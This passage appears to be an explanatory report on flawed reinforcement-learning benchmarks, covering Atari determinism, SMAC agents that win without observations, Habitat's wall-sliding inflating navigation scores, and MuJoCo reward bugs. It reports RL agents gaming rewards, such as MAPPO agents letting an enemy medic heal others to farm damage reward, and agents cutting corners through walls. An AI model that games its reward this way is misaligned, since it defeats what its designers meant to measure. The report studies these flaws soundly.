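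A mistake about the time limit can also inflate a result. The highest published score for Atlantis was 2,311,815, from the paper that introduced PPO, a widely used training algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues judge this figure almost certainly wrong, because it seems impossible to score so much in 30 minutes, but they give no corrected value. C51's developers had made the same mistake with their own Atari agent and later added an erratum to their paper. If Toromanoff and colleagues are right, the PPO score is closer to silent inflation than anything involving the Brute, although it concerns only one game out of dozens.

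Toromanoff and colleagues also measured the overall effect of the evaluation rules by retraining Rainbow under the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the human world record, Rainbow's median score was 2.61, compared with 4.20 in the original paper. The drop of 1.59 points is almost as large as the 1.8 points that separated Rainbow from the much older DQN when both followed the same rules. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from determinism, because the new rules did more than add sticky actions. The agent also no longer received a signal when it lost a life, and it had to choose from all 18 joystick actions, including ones that do nothing in a particular game.

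Some faults are in the games rather than the emulator. In 2014 Hausknecht and colleagues reported that their networks could score indefinitely in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, where episodes ended only at a 50,000-frame limit. The loop in Krull was probably a design flaw, because the game awarded an extra life each time the agent repeated it. Five years later Toromanoff and colleagues saw agents stuck in similar loops in Elevator Action and Krull. The exploits remained after they were published because the games had to stay the same for scores to be comparable.

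### From release to fix

Bellemare and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in July 2012 and published it in a journal in June 2013. By January 2014, Hausknecht and colleagues had shown that a network given only static as input could play respectably, and a newer version of the software already offered random starts. The Brute's 45 wins and the reanalysis by Hausknecht and Stone both appeared in 2015. Sticky actions followed in 2017, about four years after the journal article and more than three after the first published test for memorisation. Specialists had found the flaw early, using weak agents, and published it. The delay came afterwards, while different groups adopted no-op starts, human starts and random action lengths, so nobody could properly compare their scores.

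Sticky actions then spread unevenly. By 2021 Ecoffet and colleagues called them the community standard, but complained that a rival system had reached above-human scores on every game under mostly deterministic conditions. In 2025 Castro reported that most implementations still defaulted to no-op starts of up to 30 frames. Castro describes sticky actions as an option that can rule out trivial open-loop solutions, particularly when combined with no-op starts, but doesn't count how many recent papers use them. In 2026 Vandergrift and colleagues raised a different concern, that popular algorithms train on many copies of a game at once (up to 1,024 for PQN), although an agent in the real world has only one environment to learn from.

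## How much of a StarCraft teamwork benchmark could be won without looking?

An audit found that agents could win many battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, with little information beyond the current timestep. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) had introduced the benchmark three years earlier as a shared test for teams of cooperating agents, because researchers in that field often used small problems of their own. The Brute could win by replaying its moves because the Atari emulator repeated itself exactly. SMAC seemed to rule this out, since its designers listed both hidden information and randomness among its features.

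### Small battles with short sight

SMAC uses the war game StarCraft II but leaves out the economy and base-building. A team of up to 27 units, each controlled by a separate agent, fights a scripted enemy team. The map is 32 squares wide, but an agent sees other units only within a distance of nine and can attack only within six. It can't tell whether a teammate out of sight is dead or just far away. The main score is the win rate, the share of battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out.

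Researchers call the 14 battles maps, and most are named after the units in them. On 3s5z each side has three stalkers and five zealots, and on 5m_vs_6m five marines face six. Winning is supposed to take teamwork, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time. The learning algorithm may use the full state of the battle during training, but in tests each agent has only its own view. A high win rate therefore looked like evidence that agents could coordinate with partial information. By April 2022, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, had found SMAC in 37 of 75 published papers on cooperating agents, including 13 that used no other test.

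The designers called SMAC random because the enemy behaves differently from one run to the next and because the time a unit must wait before shooting again varies. The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted that the game's built-in AI was directing the enemy, because the enemy's behaviour looked so simple. They fixed the random seed on three maps, let agents choose actions at random, and switched the AI between difficulty levels. The rewards agreed to at least ten decimal places, and removing the AI from the game did not change them either.

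Michalski and colleagues concluded that the enemy units follow a single order, written into each map file, to march to a certain point and attack whatever they meet on the way. The units' behaviour can still vary depending on what they meet, but nothing chooses a strategy for them. More than a year later, *AIR* (2024) still reported setting the enemy AI to the highest of its seven levels.

### Agents that saw only the clock

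Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, carried out the audit. Three of them had also helped to design SMAC. They trained one set of agents on the normal observations plus the time step, and another set on only the unit's identity number and the time step. The second set are called blind agents here. Ellis and colleagues used two algorithms that were among the best on SMAC:

- MAPPO adapts PPO to teams. During training, a second network that sees the whole battle estimates how well it is going, and the agents shift towards actions that turn out better than that estimate.
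- QMIX estimates the value of each unit's possible actions and combines these into one value for the team. A higher value for one unit never lowers the team's value, so each unit can simply choose its own best action.

They trained each version three times and ran blind QMIX only on maps that blind MAPPO had not completely solved. They published the win rates as curves and describe them as follows.

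| Map | Blind MAPPO | Blind QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | Indistinguishable from MAPPO with normal observations | – |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | High win rate, but far below MAPPO with normal observations | Good, but far below QMIX with normal observations |
| MMM2 | Did not completely solve it | Good |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Learned nothing | Good |
| corridor | Learned nothing | No good policy |
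| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy | No good policy |

Overall, the blind agents did significantly worse, but they kept up on some of the most widely used maps. Gorsane and colleagues counted 18 papers that tested a variant of QMIX on 2s3z and 14 that tested one on 3s5z. Both blind algorithms failed on only four maps: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. These failures don't prove that winning there requires sight. On 2c_vs_64zg, blind MAPPO learned nothing while blind QMIX did well, so an algorithm can fail to find a winning blind sequence even when one exists.

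The blind agents also had a little information about their enemies. SMAC stops with an error if an agent chooses an impossible action, so it supplies a list of the actions currently allowed, and Ellis and colleagues let both sets of agents use this list. An agent can attack an enemy only when that enemy is within range, so the list reveals which enemies are close enough to attack, although not where they are or how badly they are hurt. A stricter test would stop this information from affecting the agent's choices, for instance by replacing every forbidden action with a default one.

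### Why a list of orders can win

As in the Atari games, if nothing in a battle is random, a fixed list of orders can do as well as a policy that responds to observations. A team needs one list for each unit, and each agent can select its list using the unit's identity number. Limited sight also stops mattering, because an agent doesn't need to see an enemy that always arrives at the same place at the same moment.

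SMAC isn't perfectly deterministic, but its armies always started a given map with the same units in the same positions. The way attacks work probably also makes a fixed list of orders more robust. If an agent orders its unit to attack an enemy beyond the unit's real striking range, the game moves the unit closer first, so an order to attack the third enemy can still work when that enemy is standing somewhere slightly different.

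Ellis and colleagues tested for the same weakness in a second way. They recorded the values that trained QMIX agents with normal observations assigned to their situation during battles, then trained a new network to predict those values with none, some or all of the observations hidden. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the typical error rose from 4 per cent of the average value with nothing hidden to 9 per cent with everything hidden. On 5m_vs_6m, it rose from 14 to 21 per cent. They infer that the agents' policies did not need to cope with many different situations.

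Predicting values without observations is weaker evidence than the win rates. The value is an estimate of the reward still to come, which shrinks as a battle goes on, so elapsed time alone should predict much of it. To choose good actions, an agent also needs to know which action is better than the others. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the network could predict the values well without any observations, but no blind agent learned a good policy.

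### Shuffling the armies

SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement for SMAC, draws new armies and starting positions for every battle. The armies start either as mirror images on opposite sides of the map or with the enemy surrounding the agents' team along four diagonals. Each army draws from three types of unit. In the settings listed in *QSIM* (2026), for example, each Terran unit has a 45 per cent chance of being a marine, 45 per cent of being a marauder and 10 per cent of being a medivac, which heals others. SMACv2 also uses each type's true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range of two, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all types.

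Blind agents did not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. Standard algorithms also did much worse than on SMAC, where researchers had reported near-perfect win rates on most maps. Ellis and colleagues describe SMACv2 win rates after 10 million training steps as roughly even when the armies were the same size and very low when the enemy had extra units, especially in battles of 20 against 23.

The old and new win rates come from different battles, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much memorisation had raised the old ones. Ellis and colleagues got a better idea of the cause when they removed the random starting positions from the five-unit battles and MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Using a single main type of unit also made the battles easier, while the change in ranges had little effect.

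*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduced MessySMAC, which keeps the original maps but adds randomness. Each battle opens with ten random steps, and there is a 15 per cent chance that the software flips the sign of the values an agent observes. Without the added randomness, after two million training steps, MAPPO won between 61 and 90 per cent of battles on five of the six maps tested, and 20.5 per cent on the sixth, 3s5z_vs_3s6z. In MessySMAC, MAPPO made notable progress only on 2c_vs_64zg.

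That drop doesn't show that MAPPO had been memorising. Flipping signs would also hurt an agent that relied on its observations, and the enemy can ambush the team during the random opening. Sticky actions were a cleaner test in this respect because they didn't corrupt the observations.

### What the old win rates still support

The audit shows that agents could have earned high scores on many maps without the skill that SMAC was meant to measure, but it doesn't show that any published agent lacked that skill. An agent that wins 95 per cent of its battles on 3s5z may be watching the enemy closely or acting only on the time elapsed, and its win rate would be the same either way. To find out which, researchers would have to disturb the trained agent's battles, as Hausknecht and Stone did with their Atari player's games. Ellis and colleagues instead trained new agents, which tested the benchmark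 but not the published agents.

The published win rates were also correct counts of battles won, so there are no corrected figures to put beside them. They can still support a claim that one algorithm learned to win these battles faster than another, but on the maps where blind agents kept up, they can't show that the algorithm had taught its agents to coordinate under uncertainty. Papers that made this second claim from those maps overstated what their results showed, which is silent inflation in the broader sense. Nobody had concealed the cause, though. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that unit types and starting positions varied from map to map, and a careful reader could have noticed that they didn't vary within a single map.

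### Game versions and a healing reward

Researchers also ran SMAC on different versions of StarCraft II, which weakened comparisons between papers. *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls version 4.10 easier than 4.6.2 and reports rerunning every baseline on the older version for fairness. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) also used 4.6.2, because SMAC's difficulty labels were based on it. *RiskQ* (2023) repeats an earlier paper's warning that performance is not comparable across versions.

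If a paper tested its own method on version 4.10 and copied a baseline's score from 4.6.2, the baseline would look too weak and the reported gain too large. None of these papers identifies a published table that mixes versions this way, and the size of any inflation is unknown. Gorsane and colleagues agree that the version can affect scores, but they found even larger differences between the QMIX scores that papers reported for the same map after the same two million training steps.

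The reward that agents learn from caused a different problem. According to Michalski and colleagues, SMAC subtracts each enemy's new health from its old health, so agents lose reward whenever an enemy heals. They thought this was unintended and might confuse agents during training. In SMAClite, their open-source imitation of SMAC, they rewarded damage and left out the penalty. Suppose an enemy with 100 health loses 50, heals completely and then dies:

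- With the penalty, the damage is worth 50 − 50 + 100 = 100.
- Without it, the damage is worth 50 + 100 = 150.

MAPPO's agents exploited the difference on MMM2 by leaving the enemy medivac alive until last, and even stopped shooting at other enemies so that it could heal them. Their average return was 24.63, although killing every enemy without any healing is worth 20. When Michalski and colleagues moved the same agents to the original SMAC, the return fell to 6.70, partly because of other differences between the two programs. They discovered the exploit early, by watching the agents play, and described it in the paper that introduced SMAClite.

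### Both versions remain in use

Researchers have adopted SMACv2 but still use SMAC. *O-MAPL* (2025), which trains agents on recorded battles, uses both. The blind agents failed on three of its four SMAC maps, so its choice of maps avoids most of the problem. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports results on both, with its clearest lead on SMACv2. *QSIM* uses eight of the original maps, including 2s3z, and SMACv2 battles for two of the game's three factions.

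Some of the easiest battles no longer separate good methods from better ones. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a SMAClite battle between two teams of three marines only to check that its changes do no harm, because ordinary QMIX already wins it 98.8 per cent of the time.

In November 2026, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* tested policies written as ordinary program code on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the four maps where the blind agents had failed. Each unit runs its own copy of the code, which counts time steps but also reads the unit's observations and stores information about enemies. Anyone reading the code can see when the policy uses the step count and when it responds to the enemy, which they couldn't tell from a win rate.

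## How did sliding along simulated walls inflate robot-navigation results?

Researchers train simulated robots in the hope that physical ones will behave the same way, so they can check a navigation score by running the same program on a real robot. A group that did this in 2019 found that agents with almost perfect success rates in simulation had widely varying success rates on the robot. Much of the problem came from a simulator setting that determined what happened when an agent walked into a wall.

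### Walls that never stop anyone

In point-goal navigation, an agent starts in a building it has never seen and must reach a given position, such as five metres ahead and three to the left, without a map. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left, turn right or stop, and it succeeds only if it uses the stop action close to the goal. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator for such tasks. The simulator loads three-dimensional scans of real buildings and can produce thousands of camera images a second, so agents can practise for far longer than a physical robot could.

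Habitat models the robot as a cylinder and, if a forward step would take it into a wall, slides it along the wall instead. Savva and colleagues disclosed this and called it "a more realistic collision model", which was fair compared with earlier simulators. In some of those, agents jumped between fixed points a metre or two apart, and in others they moved on a fine grid where collisions couldn't happen. But a physical robot with bump sensors stops when it touches something.

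In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) explain that sliding is common in video-game engines because it makes control smoother for human players. Four other simulators used in navigation research (MINOS, DeepMind Lab, AI2-THOR and the first version of Gibson) also had sliding on by default. Like the Atari console's determinism, sliding was a sensible choice for human players but caused problems with learning agents.

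Sliding reduces the harm from bad steering, since an agent that misses a doorway can drift along the wall until it is through. It also lets agents take shortcuts. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that agents trained at large scale had learned to cut corners by sliding around obstacles, following paths through space a robot can't enter.

These shortcuts come from the way Habitat measures distance. For each step, it records the straight-line distance between the agent's old and new positions, regardless of the path the agent took. Suppose an agent slides 15 centimetres along one side of a box and 20 centimetres along the next side. It has travelled 35 centimetres, but Habitat records √(15² + 20²) = 25 centimetres, the length of a straight line that passes through the corner of the box.

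### A score that stops at 1

An agent that takes such shortcuts can finish with a recorded path shorter than the shortest path available to a robot. That should have been a clear warning, but the standard measure of efficiency removed it. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, had recommended a measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

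SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

- N is the number of episodes.
- Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded in episode i and 0 if it failed.
- ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path to the goal.
- pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took.

Because the larger of the two lengths goes on the bottom of the fraction, no episode can score more than 1. Take an invented episode in which the shortest path is 10 metres:

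| Recorded path | Calculation | Score | Score without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m, with a detour | 10 / 12.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 m, the best legal path | 10 / 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 m, partly through walls | 10 / 10 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Researchers would have known from a score of 1.25 that something was wrong, but 1.00 looks like perfect navigation. Shortcuts can also offset mistakes. The agent in the last row could wander an extra two metres and still score 1.00.

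The cap has a legitimate use. In the tests by Kadian and colleagues, an agent could stop up to 20 centimetres from the goal, so a valid path might measure 9.8 metres instead of 10, and there is no reason to reward that. But the cap applies equally to a shortfall of two metres. Researchers could have kept it and separately counted the episodes in which the path was shorter than the stopping distance could explain. Anderson and colleagues had also suggested reporting contacts with obstacles alongside SPL, which would have shown how often agents touched the walls. The cap attracted little attention even after the exploit was known. Batra and colleagues describe the sliding problem and list four known weaknesses of SPL, but the cap isn't among them.

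### Nine agents in a scanned room

Kadian and colleagues tested how well simulated scores predicted real ones. They arranged tall cardboard boxes as obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, and scanned each layout to build a replica in Habitat. They used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot, with a laser scanner that measured its position with an average error of about 7 centimetres.

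They trained nine agents entirely in simulation, for 500 million steps each. Three used a depth camera, three used a colour camera, and three used depth estimated from colour images. In each group, one agent trained with sliding and perfectly accurate movements, and the other two trained without sliding but with random errors in their movements. Every agent attempted five routes in each layout, three times on the robot and three times in the replica, for 810 runs in all. The runs on the robot took 40.5 hours, and those in the replica took less than a minute.

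To compare the two sets of scores, Kadian and colleagues defined the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation between each agent's score in simulation (sᵢ) and its score in reality (rᵢ), where s̄ and r̄ are the averages:

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

A value near 1 means agents with higher simulated scores also do better on the robot, in a nearly straight-line relationship, while a value near 0 means the simulated score doesn't help predict the real one. The correlation doesn't detect uniform inflation, because adding 0.2 to every simulated score would leave it unchanged. The table therefore also gives the average SPL, calculated from the scores that Kadian and colleagues published for each agent. That average was 0.57 on the robot.

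| Replica of the room | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the robot, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation with the robot, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average SPL | 0.67 | 0.52 |

In one of the reversed pairs, an agent with a colour camera scored 0.69 in the replica with sliding on, beating an agent with a depth camera, which scored 0.64. On the robot, the colour agent scored 0.44 and the depth agent 0.59. With sliding off, they scored 0.42 and 0.58 in the replica, close to their real scores and in the same order.

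### What else changed

Kadian and colleagues varied two settings, sliding and the amount of random error in the simulated robot's movements, to find the highest correlation. The random error ranged from none to the full amount in a model of the LoCoBot. The correlation was highest with no sliding and no random error. The settings they used to represent the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, also had no random error, so the table's two columns differ only in sliding.

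However, both columns differ from the real competition in several other ways:

- The simulated body was 0.175 metres in radius and 0.61 metres high, like the LoCoBot, instead of 0.1 and 1.5 metres.
- Each turn was 30 degrees instead of 10.
- An episode lasted at most 200 steps instead of 500.
- An agent could collide at most 40 times, to protect the robot.
- The camera's field of view was 45 degrees and depth readings stopped at 10 metres, to match the robot's camera.

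Kadian and colleagues call the adjustments to the body, sensors and actions largely cosmetic, but they still measured the correlation of 0.18 on a close variant of the competition setup. The figure is also partly a ceiling effect. With sliding on, all but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in the replica, and a correlation means little when one set of scores barely varies. This is a failure of the benchmark too, since a test that almost every agent passes doesn't distinguish the ones that will work on a robot.

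The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high. Kadian and colleagues tested only nine agents in one room and chose the settings that gave the best match for those same agents. The match also depended on a good scan, since deleting 5 per cent of the triangles in the scanned model lowered the correlation by 23 per cent. These limitations cast little doubt on the main finding, because the real robot does stop at walls and a single on-off setting is hard to overfit.

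The results fit less well with the claim that agents which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". On the robot, the three agents trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. The random errors in training may explain some of that difference, but the agents trained with sliding could clearly navigate this room, where the obstacles were simple boxes.

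The agents coped less well in simulated homes and offices full of furniture. Kadian and colleagues ran all nine in the Gibson dataset, a collection of scanned buildings, with sliding on and then off. Average SPL fell from 0.61 to 0.34 for the agents trained with sliding, and from 0.63 to 0.46 for those trained without it. The first group seems to have learned to rely on sliding, but sliding inflated the second group's scores too. Even without sliding, the best of the nine agents did more than follow walls. It scored 0.59 with no map, while a simple program that had a full map of the building, headed straight for the goal and followed any wall it met scored 0.46.

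### A fix that researchers had to switch on

Four of the nine people who carried out this audit had also written the paper that introduced Habitat, and they reported the problem in the same year. The organisers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge switched sliding off. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), a paper by one of the entrants, lists other changes, including noisy cameras, noisy movements, wider turns and the loss of the perfect location sensor. The entry it describes came second by SPL with a score of only 0.146, but because so much had changed, such scores cannot show how much of the earlier results came from sliding.

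Other researchers adopted both the setting and the correlation. In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2020) switched sliding off and kept the limits of 200 steps and 40 collisions. Because the pandemic kept them from using a robot, they tested in simulation instead and cited the high correlation as a reason to trust those tests. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists the coefficient among the field's standard measures. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success at picking up objects.

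But sliding remained Habitat's default, so it stayed on in new projects unless someone knew about the problem and changed the setting, and at least one prominent project left it on.

### The same setting, four years later

In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a photograph instead of coordinates and must go to where the photograph was taken. It has to find its way around the building and work out where the goal is by comparing the photograph with what it sees. Many researchers thought reinforcement learning alone gave too weak a signal to teach a network this comparison, so they first trained the network on a related task, a step called pre-training.

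In *FGPrompt*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) stacked the photograph and the current view into a single input, so that the network could compare details from its first layer onwards. They reported that a small network with no pre-training succeeded in 90.4 per cent of episodes on Gibson, and that a larger version reached 92.3 per cent. The previous best under the same conditions was 82.0 per cent, from a pre-trained network about 50 times the size of the small one. Sun and colleagues describe how they configured the agent's camera, turns and step length, but not what happens when it hits a wall.

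Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, examined the code of six public navigation projects and found that sliding was on only in FGPrompt. FGPrompt's code contained a file that switched sliding off, but nothing appeared to use it. Monaci and colleagues installed the program, ran it with the recommended settings, and confirmed that agents could slide in both training and testing.

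They then trained FGPrompt's architecture again under both settings, along with DEBiT, a competing model with a larger network. DEBiT is pre-trained to judge the relative position of two photographs and how much they overlap. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training and testing | FGPrompt's architecture | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with sliding, tested with sliding | 83.6 | 90.5 |
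| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6 | 59.5 |
| Trained with sliding, then further trained and tested without | 65.7 | 79.6 |
| Trained without sliding, tested without | 31.7 | 81.7 |

The small network and the pre-trained one are 7 points apart with sliding on throughout, but 50 points apart with it off throughout. The larger gap undercuts the conclusion that a small network can learn image-goal navigation through reinforcement learning alone about as well as a pre-trained one. Monaci and colleagues attribute the recent success of such small networks mostly to sliding, and judge that pre-training remains essential.

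The published comparison between FGPrompt, at 92 per cent, and DEBiT, at 94, was also uneven because DEBiT's code had sliding switched off. The same problem may affect Sun and colleagues' comparison table, which gives 29.2 per cent for an earlier method, ZER. ZER's public code also switches sliding off, so the two methods faced different tests unless Sun and colleagues reran ZER with sliding. Sliding probably makes little difference to ZER, though, because its architecture scored 12.5 per cent with sliding and 13.2 without it when Monaci and colleagues trained it.

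That near-tie also shows that testing a weak agent can fail to reveal a flaw. ZER's architecture summarises the photograph and the current view separately and compares only the summaries. A variant of it did no better, scoring 13.8 per cent with sliding and 12.8 without. Tests of these agents alone would have made the setting look harmless, but the more capable architecture gained more than 50 points from sliding.

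This is a clear case of silent inflation, but the gap between the published 90.4 per cent and 31.7 per cent isn't a reliable measure of its size, because Monaci and colleagues used slightly smaller images, turns of 10 degrees instead of 30, and up to 1,000 steps instead of 500. Their version scored 83.6 per cent even with sliding.

### What the agents had learned anyway

In the table's second row, switching sliding off only at test time lowered the score of FGPrompt's architecture by 29 points and DEBiT's by 31, so both agents depended on sliding to about the same degree. DEBiT recovered almost all of its performance when it was trained without sliding, but FGPrompt's small network did far worse that way than when it was trained with sliding and tested without it.

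Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent that stops at every wall keeps getting stuck during training, so it seldom reaches the goal and gets little practice at comparing the photograph with the view from nearby. DEBiT has already learned to compare images before it starts to navigate, but the small network has to learn this from the rewards. In their explanation, sliding lets it reach the goal often enough to do so.

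They tested this by transferring parts of the agent that had trained with sliding. When they kept only the part that processes images and trained everything else from scratch without sliding, success rose from 31.7 to 38.5 per cent. Keeping only the part that chooses actions gave at most 6.1 per cent. They also used each network's image processing to estimate the goal's position. The estimates were within two metres and 20 degrees for 41.6 per cent of image pairs after training with sliding, and for 31.9 per cent after training without it. DEBiT's pre-trained network reached 96.8 per cent, but it had trained for this kind of task. Training with sliding therefore did teach a real but modest skill at comparing images, and that skill carried over.

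The small network's best result without sliding is therefore 65.7 per cent, which it reached after 100 million further training steps under the stricter rule, still with no pre-training. Sun and colleagues' architecture can learn a good deal from rewards alone, but much less than the published scores suggested. The usual advice to switch sliding off also needs refining, because sliding can be a reasonable training aid provided that the test is run without it.

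### Following written directions

Sliding also raises scores in language-guided navigation, where an agent follows instructions such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published agents on R2R-CE, a standard benchmark for this task that runs in Habitat. They changed only the sliding setting and did not retrain the agents. Without sliding, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav dropped from first place among the six, with a success rate of 67.5 per cent, to third, with 31.4 per cent.

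These scores followed the benchmark's own rules, which allow sliding. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) contrasts them with the rules of a related benchmark, RxR-CE, which forbids it. Comparisons between agents that all slide are therefore fair under those rules, but readers may not know which rule applied. Among the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed that report standard results for this kind of task, only three state whether sliding was allowed.

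Sliding inflated even the weakest agents' results here, unlike in image-goal navigation. The two oldest agents, Seq2Seq and CMA, lost more than half of their successes without it. This part of the inflation doesn't require an agent to have learned to exploit sliding, because any agent can benefit when a wall fails to stop it.

Most of the lost success seems to come from agents getting stuck rather than misunderstanding the directions. In *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)*, An, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that their agent's success rate fell from 51.98 to 20.93 per cent when they switched sliding off for testing. Adding a simple routine that tries a few other directions whenever the agent stops moving brought success back up to 48.6 per cent. With the same routine, an agent trained as well as tested without sliding reached only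 45.0 per cent, which agrees with Monaci and colleagues' finding that sliding can be useful in training.

Sliding also makes collisions harder to detect. Some navigation programs infer a collision when an agent tries to move forward but stays in place. This check fails when the agent slides, because the agent still moves. Pham and colleagues found that the check missed the collision in 78 to 88 per cent of the R2R-CE episodes in which Habitat's own collision signal had recorded one.

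## What did errors in the standard robot-control tasks do to reported scores?

Switching off sliding more than halved some navigation agents' successes. The most widely used robot-control tasks in reinforcement learning also contained errors for years, but the errors whose effect can be calculated added less than one per cent to a good score. Researchers made larger errors when they compared scores from different versions of a task.

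The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. They first appeared in 2016 in Gym, OpenAI's library of environments, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. In four of the best known, a robot has to move forward without falling:

- Ant has four legs and eight motorised joints, and stands 75 centimetres tall.
- Humanoid has two legs, two arms and 17 motors.
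- Walker2d has two legs and six motors, and moves only in a vertical plane.
- Hopper has one leg and three motors.

The Farama Foundation estimated, when it announced version 5 of the tasks, that hundreds if not thousands of papers had used them. It also described the robot models, which date from around 2012, as unrealistic. Researchers use these tasks mainly to compare learning algorithms, so nobody needs to check a score on a physical Ant, the way Kadian and colleagues ran tests on their wheeled robot.

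Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the documentation for that task, gives the reward for each step:

reward = 1 if upright + forward speed − 0.5 × (sum of squared motor forces) − 0.0005 × (sum of squared contact forces)

Speed is in metres per second, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation for a faster version of the same tasks, lists 6,000 as Ant's reward threshold, the score at which the task counts as solved. Reaching it takes at least six points a step, which requires an average speed of at least five metres per second. A return of 6,000 is therefore a convenient reference for judging the size of an error.

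### A reward for falling over

Before version 5, which came out in October 2024, the code gave the upright reward on every step, even when the robot had fallen. In Ant, the robot counts as fallen when its torso is below 0.2 metres or above 1 metre. By default a fall ends the episode, so the error affects at most one step per episode. It adds at most 1 point in Ant and Walker2d and 5 in Humanoid, where the upright reward is larger.

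With the error, an Ant that falls on its 20th step collects 20 points for being upright instead of 19. One that stays up for the whole episode collects 1,000 either way. The error therefore inflates the weakest agents' scores by the largest percentage.

The error may even have lowered scores overall. According to the Farama Foundation, agents learn faster now that only healthy robots get the bonus. This is plausible because the old code gave the bonus even on the step when the robot fell, which made falling look slightly less bad. With a fixed amount of training, slower learning could easily lower an agent's score by more than a point. CartPole also gives a point on the step that ends the episode, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list a new option that prevents this.

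Even when the upright reward works as intended, a robot can earn points without moving. An Ant that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, a sixth of the yardstick. A Humanoid that stands still earns about 5,000, so a score of that size doesn't show that the robot has learned to walk.

### Eighty-four zeros

An agent controlling Ant used to receive 111 numbers at each step. The first 27 described the robot's position and movement. The other 84 were contact forces, six for each of 14 parts, which depended on how hard the robot was hitting the ground. In June 2019 pratikac, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, ran the task with random actions and found that all 84 were always zero, although the robot was touching the ground (*Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*).

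Another user, AlexanderGri, traced the zeros to an update of the physics engine. MuJoCo 2.0 had stopped calculating these forces unless the robot's model included force sensors or the program requested them. Gym's models had no such sensors, and its code didn't request the forces. The tasks still ran normally, with the same names and the same number of observations, but Ant and Humanoid agents no longer received contact information or a penalty for hitting the ground hard.

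The missing penalty made scores too high, and for Ant the documentation sets a limit on how much. The code limits each contact value to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, so no value can contribute more than 1 to the sum. Six of the 84 belong to the ground and are always zero, which leaves 78:

- The largest possible penalty per step is 0.0005 × 78 = 0.039.
- Over 1,000 steps, it is 39 points, or 0.65 per cent of 6,000.

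Even the 39-point bound is probably too high. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (2022), the user JamesKCS installed the older MuJoCo 1.5 and recorded the range of each contact-force value over a million steps of random actions. Only 54 of the 84 values ever differed from zero. If those 54 were at their limit at every step, the penalty would be 27 points per episode. A skilled agent might produce forces that random actions don't, so 39 is the safer bound.

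The bound also covers agents that would have learned to move differently without the penalty. Removing it can't raise the score of any given behaviour by more than 39 points, so the best achievable score can't rise by more than that. But losing the observations could have changed scores by more. An agent that can't sense contact has less information to act on, as another user, tarod13, pointed out in 2019, so the broken version might be harder. But a network with 84 fewer meaningful inputs also has less to learn. Overall, the bug could have raised or lowered a published Ant score.

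A user named DanielTakeshi asked the maintainers whether learning curves from these environments could still be "trusted, reliable, or interesting". tarod13 replied that comparisons with results from older versions of MuJoCo were pointless, but comparisons between methods on the same version were as valid as ever. DanielTakeshi still worried that one paper might show that method X was the best under the old physics engine, and a later paper might show that method Y beat X under the new engine, even though X was still better under the old one. Readers would conclude that Y had replaced X, when their order had reversed because the engine changed.

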